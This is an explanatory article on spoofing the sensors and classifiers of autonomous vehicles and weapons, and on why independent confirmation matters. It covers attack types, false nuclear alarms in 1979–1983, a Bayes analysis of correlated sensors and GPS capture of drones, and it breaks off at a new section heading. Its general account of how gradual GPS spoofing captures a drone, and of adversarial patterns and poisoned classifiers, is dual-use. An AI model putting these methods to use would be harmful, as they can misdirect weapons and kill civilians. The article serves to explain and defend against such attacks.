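# Sensor spoofing against autonomous targeting, and the case for independent confirmation of threats

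## How a machine comes to see a threat, and where false data gets in

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. The practice is old in electronic warfare, but it matters more now that weapons, and the software that proposes targets for them, rely on sensors and trained classifiers to find objects and judge whether they are hostile. An adversary who controls part of the input to that judgement may get an air-defence battery to fire at empty sky, or a drone to strike a bus. The main remedy is for the system or its operator to obtain independent confirmation before acting, meaning a second report whose errors do not share a cause with those of the first. Agreement between two sensors proves little if the same attacker, fault or weather condition can mislead both.

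Much of the best experimental evidence comes from self-driving cars and small drones, because researchers can buy them, attack them and publish the results. Their sensors and software are similar enough to those of weapons for the results to be useful, despite some important differences.

### From signal to decision

When an armed drone flies over a lorry on a road, the sunlight reflected off the lorry is the physical signal. The drone's camera turns this light into a grid of numbers, the sensor reading. A detector, usually a neural network, marks one patch of the grid as an object, and a classifier gives the patch a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". (Many networks do both in one pass.) A tracker then links the detections from successive frames into one moving object with a position, speed and heading. The next step is threat classification, the judgement that the object is hostile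 or a valid target. It may draw on the label, the movement, a list of known sites and intercepted messages. The decision to engage comes last.

Only the first step involves any contact with the lorry. Each later stage works on the output of the one before it, where convincing false data looks the same as a true report. The computer security survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages for robotic vehicles. Perception turns the sensor data *z* into an estimated state *x*, planning chooses an action from that state, and control turns the choice into commands *u* for the motors. The attacker in the survey has no access to the software but can still change *x* and *u* by falsifying *z*, since both depend on it.

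The machine estimates both its own state, such as its position and velocity, and the state of its surroundings. An error in one estimate can cause an error in the other. Xu and colleagues describe an attack in which false motion data makes an image stabiliser correct for movement that isn't happening. This blurs the picture, and the classifier mislabels an object that nobody has tampered with.

### The sensors

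A machine finds its position with two kinds of sensor. A satellite navigation receiver, such as a GPS unit, picks up signals from several satellites, each carrying the time of transmission and the satellite's position. The delay of each signal gives the distance to that satellite, and several distances together give the receiver's position. Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of GPS to a lack of authentication, which means a receiver can lose the real signals and lock onto stronger counterfeits. Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which a computer calculates movement without any outside signal. Their small errors add up over time, so designers usually pair them with satellite navigation. Sound at the right pitch can shake the mechanical parts inside inertial sensors and produce false readings, though only from close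 by and with careful aim.

The remaining sensors observe the machine's surroundings. A camera records visible light in fine detail, but it depends on the lighting, and distance has to be inferred. An infrared camera records heat, so it works at night and picks out warm engines and bodies, but a heat source in the wrong place can look like either. LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional point cloud. It measures shapes precisely at moderate range, but it works less well in fog, rain and snow, and it will register a well-timed pulse from someone else's laser as an echo.

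Radar works like LiDAR but uses radio waves instead of light. It has a much longer range, works through weather, and measures speed from the shift in the echo's frequency, but it shows shape only coarsely. Radar imaging, most commonly synthetic aperture radar, combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a picture of the ground. It works through cloud and in darkness, but the pictures look unlike photographs and take training to read, which is one reason armed forces want software to read them.

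Most serious systems combine several sensors. In early fusion, the system merges the sensor data first and runs one detector on the result. In late fusion, it runs detection on each sensor's data separately and then reconciles the results. If the camera detects a lorry and the radar detects nothing, late fusion leaves the disagreement visible, so a designer can build a cross-check on it. In early fusion, a single network handles the conflict internally, and an operator may see no sign of it.

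### Where false data gets in, and in what form

An attacker can introduce false data at four points: the signal on its way to the sensor, the object's appearance, the data link or database that supplies information from elsewhere, and the classifier's training data.

Spoofing and jamming both work on the signal. Jamming floods a sensor with noise so that it reports nothing useful. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey because a jammer can block data but cannot choose false data to put in its place, and because the victim can usually tell. Both differences also separate jamming from spoofing in war. The output of a spoofed receiver looks normal.

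Decoys and adversarial patterns both deceive through appearance. A decoy is a real object built to look like a target to one or more sensors, such as an inflatable tank with a heater inside, and it may fool people as well as machines. An adversarial pattern is a shape or texture computed to make a trained classifier err, and it often doesn't fool people. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum, gives the example of a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle after small changes to its surface. Danks expects such tricks to be more common in war than in daily life, where people have little reason to use them. Armed forces most want to send machines into territory the enemy controls, where the enemy has the time and access to prepare such tricks.

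The database is the most ordinary entry point for false data, and it led to the clearest recent disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile struck a primary school in Minab. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the death toll at more than 150, while Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts it at over 170. The United States had once classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged it, but in a tool with no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on LA Times reporting.

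Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites an internal US finding that outdated data was at fault and the technology was not. The Pentagon inquiry that Vedomosti describes found old intelligence, late updates of satellite imagery and too much trust in AI. No enemy deceived anyone at Minab, but a false entry planted in a target database would pass through the same targeting process as an outdated one. A sensor pointed at the building would have confirmed that a building was there, but not whether it was a military target.

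Poisoned training data can give a classifier a hidden flaw before it ever meets a real target.

### What an attack does to a weapon

The danger of a spoofing attack is easier to judge from how it changes the system's picture of the world than from the technique used. One such change is a phantom, an object that the system reports but that does not exist. A phantom makes a car brake needlessly. It makes an air-defence battery waste a missile and reveal its launcher's position, and to a commander it may look like the start of an attack. Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate warning system can produce more false alarms than true ones.

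A removal attack makes a real object vanish from the sensor data. If the object is an incoming drone, the weapon doesn't detect it and the drone gets through. Less obviously, the attack can remove something that should have stopped a strike, such as a civilian car parked beside the target.

A wrong class means that the system detects a real object but misidentifies it. Strictly speaking, decoys belong in this category, since a plywood launcher is a real object. Firing at one wastes ammunition, which is expensive but kills nobody. The error is far worse when the system classifies a bus as a troop carrier or a friendly aircraft as a missile.

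A wrong position can concern the target or the weapon itself. A munition with a wrong reading of its own location will steer as designed but hit the wrong place, where the attacker has not accounted for the people who live there. Phantom targets can kill civilians in a similar way. A missile fired at a phantom rocket launcher is only wasted if the phantom appears in an empty field, but it kills people if the phantom appears in a village.

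### Why most false readings die on the way

A corrupted reading does harm only if it survives every step between the sensor and the action. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) treat this point most fully in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph tracing the physical interference through errors in successive components to a crash or a swerve, and labeled each link with the condition under which the error passes. Two properties recur, precision (how exactly the attacker controls the error) and continuity (how reliably the error returns from frame to frame).

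Sensor fusion stops many attacks. If a laser erases a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, the original researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore apply to a single sensor working alone. They overstate the threat to a machine with several sensors, unless the attacker can make those sensors give the same false result.

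Tracking is the next filter. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where an object should be and then moves the estimate only part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

Here *K* is a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as the filter's confidence in its own prediction rises. Suppose a stationary object is 100 metres away, *K* is 0.2, and a spoofed reading puts the object at 120 metres. The estimate moves to 104, and the next accurate reading pulls it back. After ten such false readings in a row, the estimate reaches about 118. Repeated false readings can move the estimate further than a single one can, which is why Zhang and colleagues name continuity as the main bottleneck for satellite navigation spoofing. Attackers who spoof satellite navigation often begin with an error too small to arouse suspicion and let it grow.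 An attacker trying to make a real object disappear must also sustain the attack, because trackers are built to tolerate an object that drops out for a frame or two.

Planning software filters out some errors again, sometimes by accident. One published attack placed objects around a parked car to make a victim vehicle predict that the car was about to move. Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving system, may make no prediction for an object that is not moving fast enough, so the error would go no further.

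Yet the same stages can enlarge an error. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses a laser to add a fake car to the LiDAR data. To force an emergency stop directly, the fake must appear within a few metres of the victim, where a real car returns so many points that imitation is very hard. A fake at medium range is easier to produce. If the attacker keeps it up over many frames and makes it move, the tracker accepts it, the prediction module extends its path into the victim's lane, and the victim brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

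They also ran three demonstrations on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, by inserting errors into the data:

- They switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track too short to support any prediction, so the real car disappeared from the forecast.
- A one-second delay in the LiDAR stream made an early-fusion detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
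- With an error of less than a metre in the victim's own position, the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

These tests show what happens once an error is in the system, but not how easily an attacker could put it there, because nobody attacked a physical sensor. The graphs were made by hand. Fifteen specialists each checked the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. They mostly judged the graphs correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty.

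Filters give a weapon that tracks its targets and fuses its sensors the same protection they give a car against errors that are brief or confined to one sensor. Weapons probably lack the protection that distance gives a car. A car reacts hard only to close objects, which are the hardest to fake, but many weapons engage at long range, where a target may be only a few pixels or a faint echo. A car can also slow down when in doubt, whereas a battery that holds its fire when in doubt avoids shooting at phantoms but is exposed to spoofing that hides real threats.

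### Systems that recommend and systems that engage

Sophisticated targeting software can operate with or without a person deciding whether to fire. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track, identify and prioritise candidates by itself. When it does, the operator chooses based on sensor data that an attacker may have falsified.

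The same hardware can operate with or without a person approving each target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril builds its Altius drone to carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, finds enemy radar transmitters and dives on them without an operator's approval. It classifies something as a threat solely because it emits the right type of radar signal.

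Other systems recommend targets but never fire. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon used in the Iran campaign, combines data from many sources and recommends targets and weapons to people. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In principle, a person reviewed each suggestion and could have caught false data. Danks thinks people are good at catching one kind, since nobody mistakes the turtle for a rifle, but they can do so only if they see the image. Surveillance software often discards most of what it collects and passes on only what it has marked as unusual, sometimes without the original image, so the analyst has little to check its conclusion against.

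Time pressure makes the same weakness worse. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional but technically grounded story from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes an analyst who has three minutes to review a man whom software has scored seven out of ten for membership of an enemy force. The evidence includes a machine translation of material the analyst cannot read in the original. The analyst skips part of the file and confirms the score.

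## The 1983 Soviet missile alarm and the value of a second source

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet early-warning centre reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and it soon raised the count to five. Sunlight had caused the false alarm, and nobody had attacked the system. The episode still bears on spoofing, because the officer on duty had the same problem as the operator of a deceived weapon. He had to decide how far to trust a high-confidence report of an attack from one kind of sensor before another kind could confirm it.

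### What the Oko satellites reported

The Soviet Union had radars around its territory that could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon, giving its leaders up to 15 minutes' warning. The new Oko ("eye") satellites carried infrared sensors to detect rocket exhaust soon after launch, which would extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that Cosmos 1382, the satellite monitoring the American missile fields that night, was close to the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there, its telescope viewed the fields along the edge of the Earth.

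The designers had chosen this grazing view to prevent false alarms. From the side, a rising missile soon stands out against black space. Sunlight reflected off the ground or low cloud crosses a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared light that the sensor detects. But high cloud lies above most of the absorbing air, so sunlight reflected off it can still reach the sensor. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could also line up with the satellite and the missile fields, and clouds that normally scatter sunlight in every direction could then reflect it like mirrors. When the alarm went off, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. The number of reported launches rose as one cloud after another reflected the sunlight.

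Forden and colleagues guess, from their own analysis of the geometry, that clouds caused the false alarm. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, attributes it to software that could not handle reflections of the sun. The two explanations are compatible, since the software could have misidentified sunlight reflected from the clouds as rocket exhaust.

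### What Petrov knew, and what the radars showed

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel with an engineering background, was in charge of the centre that night. His job was to judge whether a satellite warning was real and report to his superiors. He told them it was false, although he later put the odds at "50/50", according to the think tank Chatham House.

Petrov had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, as Korducki (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, so an alarm showing only five made no sense to him. The console also gave the alarm its highest reliability grade, a "3", which made him more suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that grade in those conditions. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. By Podvig's count, only seven of the system's first 13 satellites, launched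 between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. An operator who received only the word "attack", without a missile count or reliability grade, could have used very little of this knowledge.

Accounts disagree about much of the rest. Chatham House reports that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched. Forden and colleagues mention no such check and describe the satellites as taking turns to watch. If he did check, the match was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the other satellites had the same type of sensor and sent their data to the same control centre. It is also unclear whether the alarm reached the General Staff without going through him. Forden and colleagues think it possible, because Petrov remembered callers who seemed to be from the staff asking him for information. Podvig told Korducki that launch alerts went up the chain automatically.

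Sources disagree most about how close the world came to war. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says the alarm nearly led to one. Podvig disputes this because several levels of command sat above Petrov, and the leadership would at most have responded to such a warning by issuing a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. Leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding to fire. Podvig's case is stronger because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked, but nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

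The ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov counted the lack of radar confirmation among his reasons for judging the alarm false, but a blank radar screen is evidence against an attack only once the missiles are due over the horizon. If satellites give 30 minutes' warning and radars give 15, the screens stay blank for the first 15 minutes whether or not an attack is under way. Petrov reported a false alarm and then had to wait to find out whether he was right. He based his decision mainly on what he knew about the satellites and American strategy.

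The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another early-warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. It also used infrared, but from a very different angle, so that a reflection could not cause false readings from both satellites at once. A mistake in software that handled the data from both could still corrupt both readings.

### Two sensors based on different physics

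The US armed forces go further and look for confirmation from two types of sensor that respond to different physical effects, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained it to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars should pick up an echo from the missile. A sunlit cloud may look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it does not return a missile's radar echo. Radars can also give false alarms from objects that do not look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, such as the moon. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused an American radar in Greenland to report a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

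The practice proved useful in 1979 and 1980, when the American system produced several false alarms. The data came through NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that collects warnings from the sensors and passes them on. On 9 November 1979, screens showed incoming Soviet missiles, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the display looked like a full-scale attack, and that it did not seem to be a local fault because it appeared at more than one command centre. Simulated attack data had accidentally entered NORAD's computers, and the screens agreed because they all showed those computers' output.

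How the false attack reached the live display is still uncertain. The usual story, which Forden and colleagues repeat, is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says test software crossed "inexplicably" into the live display. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that four months of investigation had not reproduced the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had erred. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. A check of the satellites' raw data showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) places that check six minutes into the alarm.

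The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip in NORAD's message-sending equipment. To check that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message laid out like an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June the bomber command's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the sensor indicators on the same display boards were blank. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Bomber crews still started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault returned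 while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from phoning the president when another call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

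The sensors worked correctly in all these cases. The errors arose between the sensors and the screens, so a second source has to stay independent until it reaches the person who decides. If satellite and radar data reach that person through the same computer, one fault can corrupt both. After June 1980, the bomber command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, concluded that both the 1979 and the 1980 types of failure had been preventable.

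### What a second alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a second source adds. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = (chance of this report if there is an attack) ÷ (chance of this report if there is none)

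Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the situations a warning system judges involves a real attack. Suppose also that a satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 situations without one. These figures are invented, but attacks really are rare among the things that alert a warning system. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, by Hart and Goldwater's count, on detections that might have threatened North America, and none of those detections was an attack.

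The odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. One alarm therefore raises the odds to 990 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. Because attacks are so rare, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though the satellite correctly stays silent 99.9 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

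If an equally accurate radar whose errors are independent of the satellite's also raises an alarm, the odds of attack grow by another factor of 990, to about 98 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

That second multiplication is valid only if the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's. The denominator of the likelihood ratio should be the chance that the radar gives a false alarm when the satellite has given one. If half of the satellite's false alarms also trigger the radar, that chance is about 0.5 instead of 0.001. The likelihood ratio then falls from 990 to about 2, and the probability of an attack after two alarms is only about 16 per cent. The results for other degrees of common cause are as follows.

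| Share of the satellite's false alarms that also trigger the radar | Probability of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Even a small overlap makes a second source much less useful as confirmation. With a 10 per cent overlap, switching to a radar that detected every attack and never raised a false alarm of its own would lift the probability that an attack is real only from 49 to 50 per cent, so designers gain more by removing the shared cause of false alarms than by improving the radar.

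If the radar detects nothing by the time any missiles should be visible to it, the probability of attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This is because the radar detects nothing in 1 per cent of attacks and in 99.9 per cent of situations without one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. Even if the sensors share half their false alarms, the probability falls to about 0.2 per cent. A sensor that is nearly useless for confirming an alarm may therefore still be very good at refuting one, as long as nothing makes both sensors miss a real attack.

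Petrov's five launch reports were not independent evidence, since they came from one satellite and were all caused by sunlight. The small number of missiles, however, was evidence of a false alarm. By the same arithmetic, if only 1 real attack in 100 would open with five missiles, the likelihood ratio of his alarm drops from 990 to about 10, and the probability of attack to about 0.1 per cent. His knowledge of strategy then lowered the probability as much as a radar detecting no missiles would have. But it rested on an assumption about the enemy's plans, and an enemy who knew of that assumption could have opened with five missiles to make a real attack look like a false alarm.

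Petrov's own estimate of 50/50 was also defensible. It corresponds to a prior chance of attack of about 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 10,000, if the satellite was as good as the one in the example and we ignore the number of missiles. Many Soviet officers would have found that prior reasonable in the autumn of 1983.

Fear had already contributed to a disaster that month. On 1 September, Soviet forces shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Chatham House describes how the Soviets had confused the airliner on radar with an American reconnaissance plane when their paths crossed. The controllers had a second source in the fighter pilot sent to intercept the plane. They tried to identify it by its number of engines, in poor weather, but both aircraft had four, so the answer would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The pilot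 also reported flashing lights, which are unusual on a spy plane and might have helped tell the two apart, but the report raised no doubts on the ground.

A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 assumes that no one is trying to deceive the sensor, but an adversary who can spoof it can choose when false alarms occur. If spoofing makes them ten times as frequent, the probability that a single alarm signals a real attack falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. The adversary may also fool two sensors at once, as researchers have done by making a camera and a LiDAR report the same false object.

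### How much proof is enough

A probability does not settle whether to act. That depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from failing to act on a real attack. If the probability of attack is *p*, acting is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranged, this gives a threshold:

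act if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Starting a bomber's engines uses some fuel and disturbs a crew's sleep, but losing the bomber on the ground is far worse. If missing a real attack is 1,000 times worse than responding to a false alarm, the threshold for acting is about 0.1 per cent, and one alarm at 9 per cent easily exceeds it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Two independent alarms reach it, but one alarm does not, nor do two that share half their false causes. If acting by mistake is 1,000 times worse than failing to act on a real threat, the threshold is 99.9 per cent, which even two independent alarms do not reach.

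*M* is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that acting now would prevent, which can be much less than the total harm of the attack. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike and be used later loses less by waiting than a country that must fire at once or lose them. The Soviet plan to wait for explosions, as Podvig describes it, kept *M* low and so justified a very high standard of proof. Sheltering troops and keeping spare launchers also lower *M* for an air-defence battery. But *F* is often larger than the crew realises, since it includes the harm to people aboard an airliner that the system has mistaken for a missile.

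The formula also applies only if someone compares the evidence with the threshold. Petrov did, but crews under pressure may defer to the machine, as some did in the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

### An enemy who blinds the second sensor

If a rule requires two sensors to agree, an enemy can block the response by disabling one of them. In the worked example, the satellite and the radar would both detect about 98 per cent of attacks if nobody interfered. If the enemy blinds the radar in half of all attacks, both alarms sound in only 49 per cent. Blinding a sensor is usually easier than spoofing it, because noise is enough to blind it.

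The Russian armed forces faced a possible case of this on 25 January 1995, when their radars picked up a rocket launched from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of the American Trident, a submarine-launched missile, and found that the two would have looked the same to the radars. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high up on that route could have blinded the radars before the main attack arrived.

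Here the radars had raised the alarm and the satellites were the second source. The satellites had a clear view of the American missile fields and detected no launches, so a main attack from land was not under way. They could not detect Tridents launched from the Atlantic or the Pacific, so they could not rule out an attack from submarines. Forden and colleagues think this may explain why the leadership reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert. By 2000 most of the satellites had failed, and the system could watch the missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. During the remaining hours, Russia would have had no second source to check a radar alarm from a similar rocket.

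Confirmation can also take longer than an attack allows. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it, and that one fired from the Pacific could arrive without any warning. Soviet submarines posed the same problem for the United States because, as Hart and Goldwater noted, their missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts that officers would need to make a considered judgement.

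One reply is to treat "no data" differently from "nothing there". A working radar that detects no missiles is strong evidence against an attack, but a radar outage may be evidence for one. Suppose the radar is out of action in 1 per cent of peaceful situations, and that an enemy would blind it in half of all attacks. The likelihood ratio of an outage is then 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50. If one satellite alarm has already raised the probability of attack to 9 per cent, the outage raises it to about 83 per cent. A system that recorded the outage as "nothing there" would instead lower it to 0.1 per cent.

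To make this distinction, the operator has to know the state of each sensor. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines the American rules of 2011, which later rules may have replaced. The 2011 rules grade each type of sensor by how much of the area under threat it can cover: green for at least 75 per cent, yellow for 25 to just under 75, and red for less. An officer who sees that radar is graded red knows that an empty radar screen means little. NORAD's constant test messages also gave operators information about their equipment, by showing other command posts that the line was working. But the test messages had the same layout as a real warning, which allowed them to carry the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD then gave the test message its own layout, with no field for the number of missiles.

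Treating an outage as a sign of attack risks a false alarm. Storms and power cuts also disable sensors, and a third party could jam a radar and spoof a satellite to start a fight. The figure of 83 per cent holds only if peacetime outages are rare and independent of the satellite's false alarms.

Another reply is to require less proof for minor, reversible actions and more for serious, irreversible ones. American procedure in 1980 worked this way. Duty officers began with a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and could order steps to protect the forces, such as preparing aircraft to take off. Only a missile attack conference involved the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one. The bomber crews who started their engines on 3 June would have needed many further orders before they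 could attack. The Soviet preliminary command was a similar intermediate step, though a much more serious one.

The American rules that Hayes describes also vary the standard with the time available. Warnings of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, who may have only minutes to take cover, the rules put speed first and allow more false reports. In peacetime an operator at a regional warning site has to take two separate actions to send out a missile report, and in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. Putting speed first makes sense for a warning that sends people into shelters. It would be dangerous if the same report could fire a weapon automatically, because the decision to shoot would then rest on a threshold set for taking shelter.

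Reversible steps carry risks as well. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and an enemy could try to bring that about. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had recognised the false data in June 1980 could have coped with a real attack just afterwards. The other side may also notice the precautions. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of such errors. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own and set off a chain reaction, a defence official could not assure them that it would not happen.

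## False satellite navigation signals that lead drones astray

The false alarms of the early 1980s were accidents caused by sunlight and a faulty chip, but Russia and Ukraine now deliberately falsify satellite navigation signals to send each other's drones and missiles off course. The false signals mislead a weapon about its own position, so the attack can succeed without affecting the camera or the classifier.

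### How a receiver finds its position, and loses it

A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's delay, but its clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so the same clock error enters every measurement:

measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. The position has three coordinates and *b* is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny change in timing moves the computed position a long way.

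Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter that copies their published format but alters the timing can make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The genuine signals are also easy to overpower because they are very faint when they reach the ground.

One spoofing transmitter can imitate all the satellites at once. Its signals all travel the same path to a receiver, so they are delayed equally, and this shared delay is calculated as an error in the receiver's clock. Every receiver that accepts the signals therefore computes the same false position, wherever it really is.

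If a spoofer simply overpowers the real satellite signals, the receiver's computed position may jump, which is easy to notice. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe how their group at the University of Texas avoided such a jump. The counterfeit signals start out matched to the real ones and too weak to have any effect. The spoofer then makes them slightly stronger than the real signals, and the receiver begins to follow them while both give the same position. The spoofer then gradually shifts their timing, and the computed position moves away from the true one.

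The autopilot steers by the false position, so if the receiver reports that the drone has drifted east, the autopilot flies it west. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* defines a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually control the drone's estimates of its own position and velocity. The drone may then fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm.

### The White Sands test

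On 19 June 2012, the Texas group tried this on a real aircraft at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. They used a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 10 pounds (4.5 kilograms) and similar to those police forces flew. Its navigation filter combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and inertial sensors. The aircraft hovered about 60 feet (18 metres) above the ground, and the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

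The counterfeit signals captured the receiver at once. The spoofer's operator then introduced a false velocity, and the autopilot flew the aircraft in the opposite direction to correct an error that did not exist. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

The Hornet Mini took its height from the altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported, but its filter still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. In the last three demonstrations, the operator faked a climb and forced the aircraft sharply downward, even though the altimeter was working. A second sensor gives less protection than it seems to if the spoofed sensor still influences the prediction.

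In this and other tests at the university, the group achieved short-term control in three dimensions. Steering the drone was harder than capturing it, because the operator had to know its true position to within metres in real time. Shepard and colleagues concluded that a spoofer can easily crash a drone but not easily fly one precisely. The aircraft was hovering, and the team planned to try a moving one the following year, according to SecurityWeek.

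Accounts differ on how the aircraft was set up. Shepard and colleagues say it was in its standard configuration. The manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, sold its aircraft with a mode for flying without GPS. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) says this mode was off because the test concerned an aircraft that relied on GPS. The mode might not have helped anyway, since a fallback for lost signals has nothing to trigger it when the signals look normal.

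The result applies directly to weapons that navigate by civilian signals, as many cheap drones do. It is much weaker evidence about weapons with encrypted receivers.

### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

In December 2011, six months before the test, Iran captured an RQ-170 surveillance drone flown by the CIA. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links, leaving the autopilot with only GPS to navigate home. He said Iran then supplied false coordinates, so that the drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

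The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage, which fits this story because a rough landing could cause it. The main evidence against the claim is that such a drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian account "highly questionable". Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the capture when WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* appeared.

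Some experts suggested that Iran could have got around the encryption by jamming the military signals and spoofing the civilian ones, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian signals whenever it lost the military ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 worked like this. Such a fallback is still a design risk, because an enemy can force a weapon to use the less secure signal by jamming the more secure one.

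### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

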